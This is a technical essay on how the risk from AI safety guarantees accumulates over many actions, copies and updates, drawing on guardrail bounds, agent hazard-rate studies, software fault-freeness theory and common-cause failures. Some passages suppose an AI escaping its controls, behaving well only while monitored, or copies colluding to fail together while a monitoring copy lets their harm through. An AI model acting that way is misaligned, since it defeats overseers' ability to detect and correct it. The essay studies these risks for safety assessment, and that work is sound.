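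The rejection threshold C is different, because the guardrail allows a risk of up to C for every action. Over T actions, harm can happen in two ways. Either the guardrail's estimate is too low at some point, which has a probability of at most δ, or harm follows an action whose estimate was valid. In the latter case, the true probability of harm was at most C for each action, so the union bound gives at most TC in total. The aggregate risk is therefore at most

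δ + TC.

This bound has the same form as γ + cT. The sum is valid even if nobody notices when harm occurs, whereas the product formula requires that someone does. If δ is 0.1% and C is one in a million, the two terms are equal after 1,000 actions, and the bound reaches 100% before a million. A time-uniform guarantee stops doubt about the theories from accumulating, but the risk that the guardrail allows on each action still adds up.

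### Copies that learn separately

Bengio and colleagues consider a single stream of observations. If many copies of a system feed one shared record and use the same posterior, a single δ covers all of them together, but each action by each copy can still add as much as C.

If each copy learns only from its own data, each has its own posterior and its own chance of discarding the true theory. For M copies, the chance that at least one does so is at most Mδ. With δ at 0.1% and 1,000 copies, this bound is 100%, which gives no assurance. To keep the total within δ, the developer could limit each copy's chance to δ/M, but then α must also be M times smaller. Each copy would keep more theories, including more alarming ones, and refuse more actions.

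The developer can mostly avoid this problem by training the copies on shared data before they separate. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.1% and shared data raise its posterior to 50%. With δ at 0.1%, the guarantee fails for a copy only if the theory's posterior in that copy falls from 50% to one in a million. By the supermartingale argument, the chance of this is at most two in a million for each copy, and at most 0.2% that it happens in any of 1,000 copies. The guarantee no longer covers the actions of a copy that discards the true theory, though such a copy does not necessarily cause harm.

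### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine, or "bandit", with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the arm's average reward. The agent sees the features but not the list, so it starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about the list and learns from the rewards. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly equal to the best arm's average reward, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous.

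The experiment used 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for different guardrails and values of C. If each action has a 0.1 probability of harm, the chance of at least one harm over 25 steps is about 93%. Even a guardrail with access to the true theory allowed frequent explosions at C = 0.1, though it allowed almost none when C was small enough.

A guardrail without access to the true theory performed very differently depending on α. With α near zero, it kept many theories and rejected almost every action, even at larger values of C, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At C = 0.1, early explosions became common enough to reduce the reward as well. When an action's true probability of harm was 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

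With 1,024 equally likely theories, the proposition guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below about 0.00005. The values of α that give a strong guarantee are therefore near those at which the guardrail refuses almost everything. Bengio's post on the work, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, lists excessive caution and the difficulty of calculating the posteriors among the open problems. The slot machine is small enough for exact calculation, but a realistic world model would require approximations, and the proof does not cover their errors.

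### Thresholds that shrink

One way to keep the total risk finite is to lower the threshold after every action. Let R be the acceptable total, and let the threshold for action t be

Cₜ = 6R/(π²t²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the thresholds add up to exactly R. The aggregate risk is then at most δ + R, however long the system runs.

The price is that the system soon has almost no risk left to take. If R is 1%, the thresholds are:

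| Action | Highest permitted probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.6% |
| 10th | 0.006% |
| 1,000th | 6 in a billion |
| 1,000,000th | 6 in 10¹⁵ |

The first ten actions receive 94% of the total allowed risk. If even the safest useful action has an estimated risk of one in a billion, the guardrail blocks every useful action after about the first 2,500. A constant threshold of one in a billion would allow 10 million actions for the same total risk.

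A different schedule could lower the threshold more slowly, but no schedule can permit useful work forever if each useful action carries at least some fixed risk. If that minimum is one in a billion and the total allowed risk is 1%, no schedule can allow more than 10 million useful actions. The operator can make better use of the total by subtracting each action's estimated risk instead of the full threshold, so that very safe actions use up very little of it. Even then, the system can continue indefinitely only if the estimates fall fast enough for their sum to be finite. More data can reduce doubt about which theory is right, but it cannot remove the risk that remains under the true theory.

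### Do agents' errors arrive at a constant rate?

Most of the evidence on how AI agents' errors accumulate comes from tests of whether they complete tasks. These tests can show whether mistakes become more or less likely as a task goes on, but not how often an agent causes harm. An agent can fail harmlessly by giving up on a programming task, or cause harm by successfully carrying out a cyberattack.

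Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed results from METR, which measures the capabilities of AI agents. METR tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each took a human. Ord found that a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failure for each minute of human working time, fitted the data fairly well. Each agent would then have a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

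The model also predicts 80% success on tasks about a third as long as an agent's half-life, and 99% success on tasks about a seventieth as long. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks, which are about a quarter as long rather than the predicted third. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that tasks had to be four to six times shorter for 80% success than for 50%, and that the data were too limited to measure reliability of 95% or more with confidence.

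In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of getting through a task of length t is e^(−(t/λ)^k). The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents, with every agent below 1, and about 0.37 for humans.

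If k is 0.6, an agent has a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long as its half-life, compared with 25% under a constant hazard rate. But for 99% reliability, tasks would have to be about 1,200 times shorter than the half-life, compared with 70 times shorter under a constant rate. Ord warned that another curve fits the data about as well and gives 99% horizons 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. Even if k is 0.6, the agent would eventually fail, because the hazard rate falls too slowly to keep its sum over time from growing without limit. On a task 100 times as long as the half-life, the agent would succeed about one time in 60,000.

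The apparent decline could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half its tasks and ten hours on the rest. It would complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. If we treated all the tasks as alike, its hazard rate would seem to fall sharply after the first hour, even though it is constant within each task.

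Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot distinguish these explanations. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard rate, but some tasks were harder than others. The fitted k was 0.53, close to the value that had persuaded Ord that hazard rates fall.

Repeated attempts at the same task help show how much of the variation in an agent's results comes from differences between tasks and how much comes from chance. The more the results vary between attempts at the same task, the larger the part chance plays. Zhao used repeated attempts in METR's data to estimate k and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate. For nine of the ten strongest agents in the newer data, the estimates suggested a rising one. However, none of the ten showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times.

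These estimates also assume that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. The model gpt-oss-20b scored 32 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96. Longer chains put longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half in gpt-oss-20b.

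This is strong evidence that the error rate per step isn't fixed for these two models, although arithmetic chains are much simpler than the work agents do. If harmful errors behave the same way, multiplying the rate per action from short tests by the number of actions in a long episode would understate the risk.

Dividing the work into shorter tasks may help. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to its short-task level. In practice, someone or something would have to check that intermediate value. Shorter episodes may keep the hazard rate from rising within each one, but the risk over years still grows with the number of episodes.

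## Doubt about the guarantee itself

### When a monthly risk compounds

Suppose that running a certain AI system for one month has a 5% chance of destroying the world. If each month carries an independent 5% risk, the product formula gives a five-year risk of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. That figure is wrong if the 5% instead expresses doubt about whether the system is dangerous at all.

In the simplest case of such doubt, the system has a 95% chance of being completely safe and a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe as soon as someone switches it on. The total risk is 5% after a month and still 5% after five years. Running a thousand identical copies does not raise it, because either all of them are safe or none is. If the catastrophe has not happened by the second day, people can conclude that the system is safe.

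Real doubt often combines a one-time risk with one that recurs. Suppose there is a 4% chance of catastrophe when a system is switched on and, if it gets past that point, a 1% chance each month. The risk in the first month is about 5%, but the risk over five years is 47%. People who run large computer systems face both kinds of risk. Hardware can fail at any time, but much of the risk comes when they turn on a new machine or deploy new code.

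An AI system could also be safe at first and become dangerous later, for example by finding a way out of its controls. If the chance of this is the same every second, the risk compounds after all. It may be easier to estimate the chance that the system becomes dangerous at some point in its planned life than the chance per second. But anyone deciding how long to run the system needs to know whether the risk comes early or late.

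Risk compounds across independent episodes whether the uncertainty comes from randomness in the system or from our ignorance of it. For example, a model might always give the same answer to the same question, and give harmful answers to 1% of all possible questions, without anyone knowing which ones. If users' questions are like random picks from the whole set, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 questions is 63%. The uncertainty is epistemic, since the answers are already fixed, but the risk compounds because each new question tests a different part of the model. Asking one randomly picked question 100 times would carry only a 1% risk, because the answer would be the same each time.

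### A flaw that every copy shares

A guarantee can be wrong because the world model leaves something out, the specification permits a harm, or the verifier has a bug. We can call any such error a shared flaw. It is present in every copy with probability q and, if present, causes harm at rate r per episode. If we assume for now that a system without the flaw never causes harm, the chance of N harmless episodes is

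(1 − q) + q(1 − r)^N.

The first term is the chance that there is no flaw, in which case any number of episodes will be harmless. The second is the chance that a flaw exists but has not yet caused harm, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. The chance of avoiding harm therefore never falls below 1 − q.

Suppose that q and r are both one in 1,000. The average rate of harm is then qr, or one in a million per episode. Here is how this compares with independent failures at the same average rate:

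| Episodes | Expected harms | Risk of any harm if independent | Risk of any harm with a shared flaw | Expected harms if the flaw exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.06% | 1 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% | 0.1% | 1 million |

Over a million episodes, the expected number of harms is one, whether failures are independent or come from a shared flaw. If they are independent, at least one harm is likely, but probably no more than a few. With a shared flaw, there is a 99.9% chance of no harm and a 0.1% chance of about a thousand harms.

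A system without the flaw may still cause harm at a rate up to the certified bound p. There are then two ways for harm to happen. Either the flaw exists, which has probability q, or the guarantee is sound and harm happens anyway, which has probability at most Np by the union bound. The aggregate risk is therefore at most

q + Np.

A tighter proof barely reduces this total once Np is much smaller than q. Suppose q is 0.1% and the system runs a billion episodes a day for a year. With p at 10⁻¹², the total is about 37%, almost all of it from Np. With p at 10⁻¹⁵, it is 0.14%. Making p another thousand times smaller reduces the total only to 0.10%, nearly all of it from q. From then on, the developer can lower the total only by becoming more confident that the guarantee is right.

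### How likely is a flaw?

A very low estimate of risk may be less reliable than it looks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. In their example, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. (The second one in 1,000 covers the whole activity, so it corresponds to the chance that a flaw ever causes harm, not to r.)

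Ord and colleagues argue that extra doubt tends to raise a risk estimate that is close to zero, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that extra doubt might just as well lower a moderate estimate.

Ord and colleagues draw on several sources to estimate a plausible chance of error. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, despite having strong reasons to be careful. Based on such figures, Ord and colleagues consider one in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in a simple calculation.

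Their main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. A safety analysis put the risk that it would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The analysis did contain an error, which was to treat the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, even though nobody would have survived to observe its destruction. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed this. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flawed safety argument does not mean that the system is unsafe. For a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests allowing for a roughly 1% to 10% chance that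 the safety assessment is wrong.

These figures come from arguments that people wrote and checked by hand. A computer-checked certificate should contain far fewer slips in calculation. But Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation from errors in the model and in the theory behind it, and a proof checker does not catch errors in the model or theory. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4–8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which checking the arithmetic would not have revealed.

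A second argument can reduce q if it does not depend on the first. The case that the Large Hadron Collider would not create dangerous black holes has three layers. Such black holes should quickly decay. If they didn't decay, they should keep their electric charge, and matter would have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays have long been producing. If both claims are wrong, the long lives of dense stars still limit how fast black holes could grow. For an AI system, two verifiers that use the same world model would not be independent, because one omission in the model could cause errors in both.

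### The probability that software has no faults

When the remaining risk p is zero, software engineers call 1 − q the probability of fault-freeness, or of "perfection". A perfect program in this sense will never fail in the specified way, however long it runs.

*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) explains why confidence that a system is perfect can be more useful than a failure rate. Suppose a safety system will face 100 demands in its life and we want to be 99% sure that it handles all of them. Its probability of failure must then be at most about one in 10,000 per demand. For 10,000 demands, it must be at most about one in a million. But if we are 99% sure that the system is perfect, we can be at least 99% sure that it will handle any number of demands.

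A finished program either is perfect or isn't, so Zhao and colleagues offer two interpretations of the probability that it is perfect. It can express an observer's degree of belief, or it can be the share of perfect programs among all those that the same development process might have produced for the same problem. Under the second interpretation, the probability could be estimated from the record of earlier, similar products. But nobody can know for certain that an earlier product was perfect, only that it ran for a long time without failing.

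*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this idea to explain how aircraft certification works in practice. All the aircraft of one type might make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, but flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000, too few to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Regulators rely instead on guidelines for how companies develop and check the software. The guidelines set 26 objectives for the least critical of four levels of software and 71 for the most critical. In this theory, meeting more objectives justifies more confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. To put a number on that confidence, Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a set of objectives might ever fail.

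Confidence that software has no faults is not enough if the software would fail too often when it does have them. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, imagine avionics software with a 90% chance of having no catastrophic faults, but a 1% chance of failure per flight if it does have them. Few people would accept that risk, so certifiers also need evidence about how likely the software is to fail if it has faults.

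A large AI model is unlikely to be perfect, but a simple monitor that can stop it might be. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier result for such pairs. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect. Even if an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the main system, the pair fails on average at most once in a million demands. This calculation assumes only that whether the monitor is imperfect is independent of whether the main system fails on a given demand, not that the two systems' failures are independent.

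But the average accident rate doesn't show that any flaw in the monitor is present on every demand. If the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect (q) and the main system fails on one in 10,000 demands (r), the main system can be expected to fail 100 times over a million demands. An imperfect monitor might miss all 100 failures. Because a perfect monitor would miss none, the chance of at least one accident is at most 1%, compared with 63% if accidents were independent and had the same average rate.

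### What harmless operation proves

Every harmless episode is some evidence against a flaw. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that the flaw exists after t harmless episodes:

q(1 − r)^t / [(1 − q) + q(1 − r)^t].

Suppose q is 1% and the system has run a million harmless episodes. If the flaw would cause harm once in 100,000 episodes, the chance that it exists has fallen to about one in two million. If it would cause harm once in a million episodes, the chance is 0.37%. If it would cause harm once in a billion, the chance is still almost exactly 1%.

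We don't know r, but we can find the value that makes further operation most dangerous. Suppose the next stage will have k times as many episodes as all past operation. Let x = (1 − r)^t, which is the chance that the flaw would have stayed hidden so far. The chance that it would also stay hidden throughout the next stage is x^k. Given the harmless record, the risk in the next stage is therefore

qx(1 − x^k) / [(1 − q) + qx].

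If the next stage is as large as all past operation, k is 1. For small q, the denominator is close to 1, so the risk is about qx(1 − x). This is highest when x is one half, which gives q/4. A flaw at this peak has an even chance of having stayed hidden so far, so its rate is about 0.69/t. A much more frequent flaw would probably have appeared already, and a much rarer one would probably stay hidden in the next stage too.

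The exact maximum for k = 1 is (1 − √(1 − q)) / (1 + √(1 − q)). With q at 1%, doubling the total exposure therefore carries a risk of at most 0.25%. Larger steps carry more:

| Next stage compared with all past operation | Highest risk from the flaw (q = 1%) |
|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 0.035% |
| Equally large | 0.25% |
| 5 times as large | 0.58% |
| 10 times as large | 0.72% |
| 100 times as large | 0.95% |

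For very large steps, the limit approaches q, because past operation is then too short to tell us much.

This method is a simple case of conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before seeing any data. The conservative version needs only the beliefs the assessor can justify, here the value of q, and uses the worst prediction consistent with them. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst case can always be a single failure rate, because any mixture of possible rates can be replaced with one rate that has the same chance of having caused no failures so far, and this never makes the future look safer. They calculate that, if the next stage is as large as all past operation, a 50% prior chance that the system is fault-free supports more than 80% confidence that it won't fail during that stage,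 and a 90% chance supports more than 95%.

Guessing the rest of the prior can be dangerous. An assessor who knows nothing about r might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Strigini and Povyakalo note that this makes confidence grow very quickly, because a few successes rule out most of the high failure rates. This happens even though the assumption looks pessimistic, since it implies that a faulty system fails half the time on average.

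Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated that an assessor who starts with all failure rates equally likely needs 4,602 demands without failure to be 99% confident in the next 46. Under the worst prior that agrees with that assumption on only three ranges of failure rates, the assessor needs between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. The roughly tenfold gap comes entirely from details of the prior that the assessor may have had no reason to believe.

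### Releasing a system in stages

Operators can use these limits to decide how fast to expand a new system. They start small, and if nothing goes wrong, that record justifies a larger stage. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this approach to self-driving vehicles. If there is a 90% prior chance that the vehicles have no dangerous faults, any period of operation without accidents supports about 94% confidence that the next period, with five times the exposure, will also have none.

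They also give the example of a test fleet whose developer has 80% prior confidence and wants at least a 90% chance of no accident in the next stage. This allows the next stage to have three times the past exposure. One vehicle runs for a month, then three vehicles run for a month, then nine. If there are no accidents, the fleet has accumulated 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or 4.3 months of driving for nine vehicles.

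The first stage has no track record, so the developer must justify it entirely with other evidence, such as simulations, inspection of the design and tests before release.

A growing fleet uses up its permitted exposure sooner. If five times the past exposure is acceptable, a fleet of constant size that has run for a year can run for five more. If the fleet has grown steadily from nothing over that year and keeps growing at the same rate, the allowance lasts only about a year and a half. In one simulation by Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles complete a two-year pilot, which would justify running the same five for ten more years. If a factory instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the allowance lasts 15.4 months.

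AI services can grow much faster than that. If use doubles every three months, an allowance of five times the past exposure lasts about eight months, no matter how long the service has run. A developer can also start millions of copies of a program without building anything. If it goes from a trial of a million episodes to a billion episodes a day, the first day adds 1,000 times the past exposure. With q at 1%, the worst-case risk for that day is 0.99%, so the trial provides almost no protection against the worst flaw.

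When exposure grows by repeated doubling, the worst-case risk at each step is 0.25%. Ten doublings multiply total exposure by about 1,000. The total risk from the flaw still cannot exceed 1%, the chance that it exists, even though the ten worst-case risks add up to 2.5%. That sum is too high because it assumes a different worst-case flaw at each step, and the system can't have all of them.

Releasing in stages can reduce the number of harms. In the earlier example, where q and r are both one in 1,000, running a million episodes at once would cause about 1,000 harms if the flaw exists. An operator who starts with 1,000 episodes, expands gradually and stops at the first harm would see only one, provided that someone notices it in time. The overall chance of at least one harm is still about 0.1%. For an irreversible harm, stages therefore help only if they reveal warning signs first or give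 the developer time to find the flaw.

### After a failure

A single failure ends this kind of argument, because it proves that the software has a fault. If the assessor has justified nothing except q, the system could then, in the worst case, fail on almost every demand. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as an advantage, since a product believed to be practically faultless should go out of service while engineers investigate the failure.

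Salako and Muhammad cite an older result that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. In their example of 46 future demands, one failure raises the number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229 if all failure rates start out equally likely. Under the worst-case priors, the requirement rises to between about 52,000 and 63,000. With some weaker prior evidence, no amount of later success would be enough.

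A very large service can meet its bound and still cause a harm on its first day, so a first harm may not contradict the guarantee. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes inadequate once an acceptably safe system has run long enough for accidents to be expected. Their method cannot tell whether a single early accident was bad luck or the result of an accident rate that is far too high. After many accidents, ordinary statistics can estimate the rate.

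### When the past is a poor guide

The limits above assume that a flaw has the same chance of causing harm in every episode, past and future. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) model an assessor who has some doubt about independence, using a self-driving car's classifier whose chance of failing can depend on whether its previous decision was correct. As the record of correct decisions grows, worst-case confidence that the classifier's failure rate is below 1% rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of successes may mean that the classifier is reliable, or that it has had a streak of successes during a long period of easy conditions. The smaller the initial doubt about independence, the longer the record remains useful.

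Updates are a more common problem, because the old version's safety record counts for the new version only if there is reason to think that the change did not make the system less safe. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) consider changes that should make a system safer however safe it was before, such as adding an independent monitor. If the assessor is 95% sure that the change did not reduce safety, even an unlimited record of safe operation with the old version supports only 95% worst-case confidence that the new version is safe enough at release.

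With weaker assumptions, a good record for the old system can even lower confidence in the new one. An assessor might know only that systems built in the new way are usually at least as safe as systems built in the old way. In one example by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, worst-case confidence in the new system rises until the old one has handled about 500 million demands without failure, and then falls. The old system has by then proved so safe that it may be one of the few that are safer than their newer counterparts, in which case its record is weak evidence that the new system is safe.

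Frequent updates also make doubt compound again. If each update has a 0.1% chance of introducing a dangerous flaw, weekly updates add at most 5.2 percentage points a year to the total risk. In the example of the world-destroying system, if the developer replaced the system every month and each new one had an independent 5% chance of being dangerous, the risk would reach 95% over five years.

A change in how people use the system can also invalidate the record, even if the software stays the same. Data from summer driving are weak evidence about winter driving, and one test vehicle cannot cover every region where a future fleet will drive. In the model, a new use can greatly increase r without changing q. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a claim of fault-freeness carries over to any new use with the same range of demands and the same required responses, because software without faults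 does not fail on any of those demands. The full range of demands on a general-purpose AI model is hard to specify.

The hardest case is a flaw that causes no harm until some condition changes. Ord and colleagues mention a bug in a search routine in Java's standard libraries that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. An AI system could similarly behave well while people monitor it closely, or until it gains access to something it can misuse. If r is exactly zero before the change, harmless episodes are equally likely with and without the flaw, so no number of them changes q. The limit of q/4 for doubling exposure no longer applies, and the risk in the stage when the condition changes can be as high as q. To reduce that risk beforehand, the developer would have to create the condition in a safe test or find the flaw by examining the system.

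## Copies that fail together

A flaw in the guarantee is one of several reasons many copies of a system might cause harm together. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple component failures that result from shared root causes. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) add in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* that such a failure also needs a coupling mechanism, something that lets the cause reach several components at once. Copies of an AI system can fail together because they share a defect, one outside event affects them all, a failure spreads between them, or they coordinate.

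### Four routes to joint failure

Copies of a model share its defects, but they don't necessarily fail at the same moment. If only an unusual request triggers a defect, and users' requests are unrelated, the harms will be scattered over weeks or years. They will happen all at once only if many copies receive the same trigger at the same time.

An outside event can make copies fail together, even when the trigger is rare for any one copy. Once a crew closes a lane, for example, every driverless car that passes meets the same situation. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the driverless-taxi company Waymo describes seven cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. A month earlier, five had driven into construction zones in Phoenix on a single day.

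An event can also overload something that all the copies rely on. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly one-third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, but they occasionally request a confirmation check first. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, quotes Waymo's explanation that a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed responses. Some cars froze in the road and blocked others.

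A backlog like this can build up quickly. A support team that can answer ten requests a minute could keep up with 1,000 cars that each normally ask for help once every 200 minutes, because only five requests would come in each minute. But if a blackout made each car ask ten times as often, 50 would come in each minute, and after an hour 2,400 would be waiting. Testing one car during a blackout would not reveal the problem, because the team would answer that car's request at once.

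Failures can also spread from copy to copy, for example through messages, shared files or code that one agent writes and another reuses. Suppose each failing copy causes m others to fail on average, and each of those causes m more. The average total, including the initial failure, is then 1 + m + m² + …, which equals 1/(1 − m) if m is below 1. That is two failures if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, only the size of the fleet limits the average total. A bound measured on isolated copies covers only the initial failures, so with m at 0.9 the expected number of harms could be ten times Np. The union bound holds only if p includes the failures that other copies set off.

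Deliberate coordination is different because the copies would choose when to fail. They might behave well until a certain date or news event and then all cause harm. They might not need to communicate, since copies of the same model with the same information will often make the same choice. A copy that monitors another could reliably catch ordinary mistakes but let through the harmful actions they are coordinating on, so its usual miss rate would not indicate the risk. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites recent work on collusion among AI agents. Such results would be hard to turn into a probability for these calculations, because copies that coordinate could also behave differently during tests.

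It can take time to find out why many copies failed together. At least 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan one evening in 2026 (Reuters, 2026). The police blamed a "system failure", but investigators had not yet established the cause.

### Two safeguards that share a cause

Joint failures cause the largest errors in calculations about redundancy, where harm requires several safeguards to fail at once. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard argument that if two components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, then both fail with probability at most 1/n².

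The beta-factor model is a simple way to drop the assumption of independence. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables both, and that the rest are independent. The shared failures then have probability β/n, and the chance that both components fail separately is ((1 − β)/n)². So the probability of losing both is about

β/n + ((1 − β)/n)².

| Each component fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, β = 1% | Both fail, β = 10% |
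|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |

Making each component 1,000 times more reliable reduces the risk from independent failures a millionfold, but the risk from shared causes only a thousandfold. For very reliable components, almost all of the remaining risk therefore comes from shared causes. The figure of 1/n² is right within a factor of two only if β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, is no more than about 1/n. For two components that each fail once in a million, that means at most one failure in a million can have a shared cause.

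Adding more components of the same kind helps less than people might expect. In the beta-factor model, a shared cause always disables the whole group, so a third component would leave the β/n term unchanged. A risk-assessment handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes a more flexible version in which a shared cause may disable only some of the group. This version adds a second fraction, γ, which is the chance that a cause that has disabled two components also disables a third. If each component fails one time in 1,000, β is 10% and γ is 50%, the probability that all three fail is about one in 20,000. The third component halves the risk of total failure, whereas it would cut that risk by a factor of 1,000 if the components failed independently.

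The NRC estimates these fractions from records of failures at nuclear plants, and considers the beta-factor model useful mainly when such records are scarce. They are usually scarce for software, and Shorthill and colleagues cite the lack of operating data as one reason for their work.

Using different equipment reduces β, but the equipment may still share some causes of failure. The industry standard that the NRC follows lists four factors that can link failures: service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. The plant had two kinds of drive so that one fault would not stop both, but the pumps contained similar parts. Two AI monitors from different companies could likewise fail together if they ran in one data centre or read the same incomplete log.

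### Programs written independently

Redundancy works well for hardware partly because physical parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that it does not necessarily work as well for software, because software faults are in the design. Two copies of one program will make the same mistake on the same input.

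N-version programming is an attempt to solve this problem. Several teams write the same program separately, the system runs all the versions together, and a majority vote decides the output. The Airbus A310 used a related method, in which two programs controlled the flaps and slats on its wings. If the programs' results differed by too much, the system disconnected itself and the pilots followed a backup procedure.

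*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they had strong reasons to trust.

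Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Their figures also show how much redundancy was still worth:

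| Failures per million tests | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| One program, on average | – | 702 |
| Both programs of a pair, on average | 0.36 | 13 |
| At least two programs out of three, on average | 1.1 | 37 |

Adding a second program made total failure about 54 times rarer. It would have been nearly 2,000 times rarer if the programs had failed independently. In the beta-factor model, the observed reduction corresponds to a β of about 2%.

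Pairs of programs differed widely from the average. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed in every one of those tests too. The Irvine program failed 936 times in all, so less than one joint failure would be expected if the two programs had failed independently. The Irvine program would have been worthless as a check on the Virginia program. A developer with only these two programs and a few hundred tests could not have known this.

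Many of the shared mistakes came from the problem itself. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. The angle from one point to the other two is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

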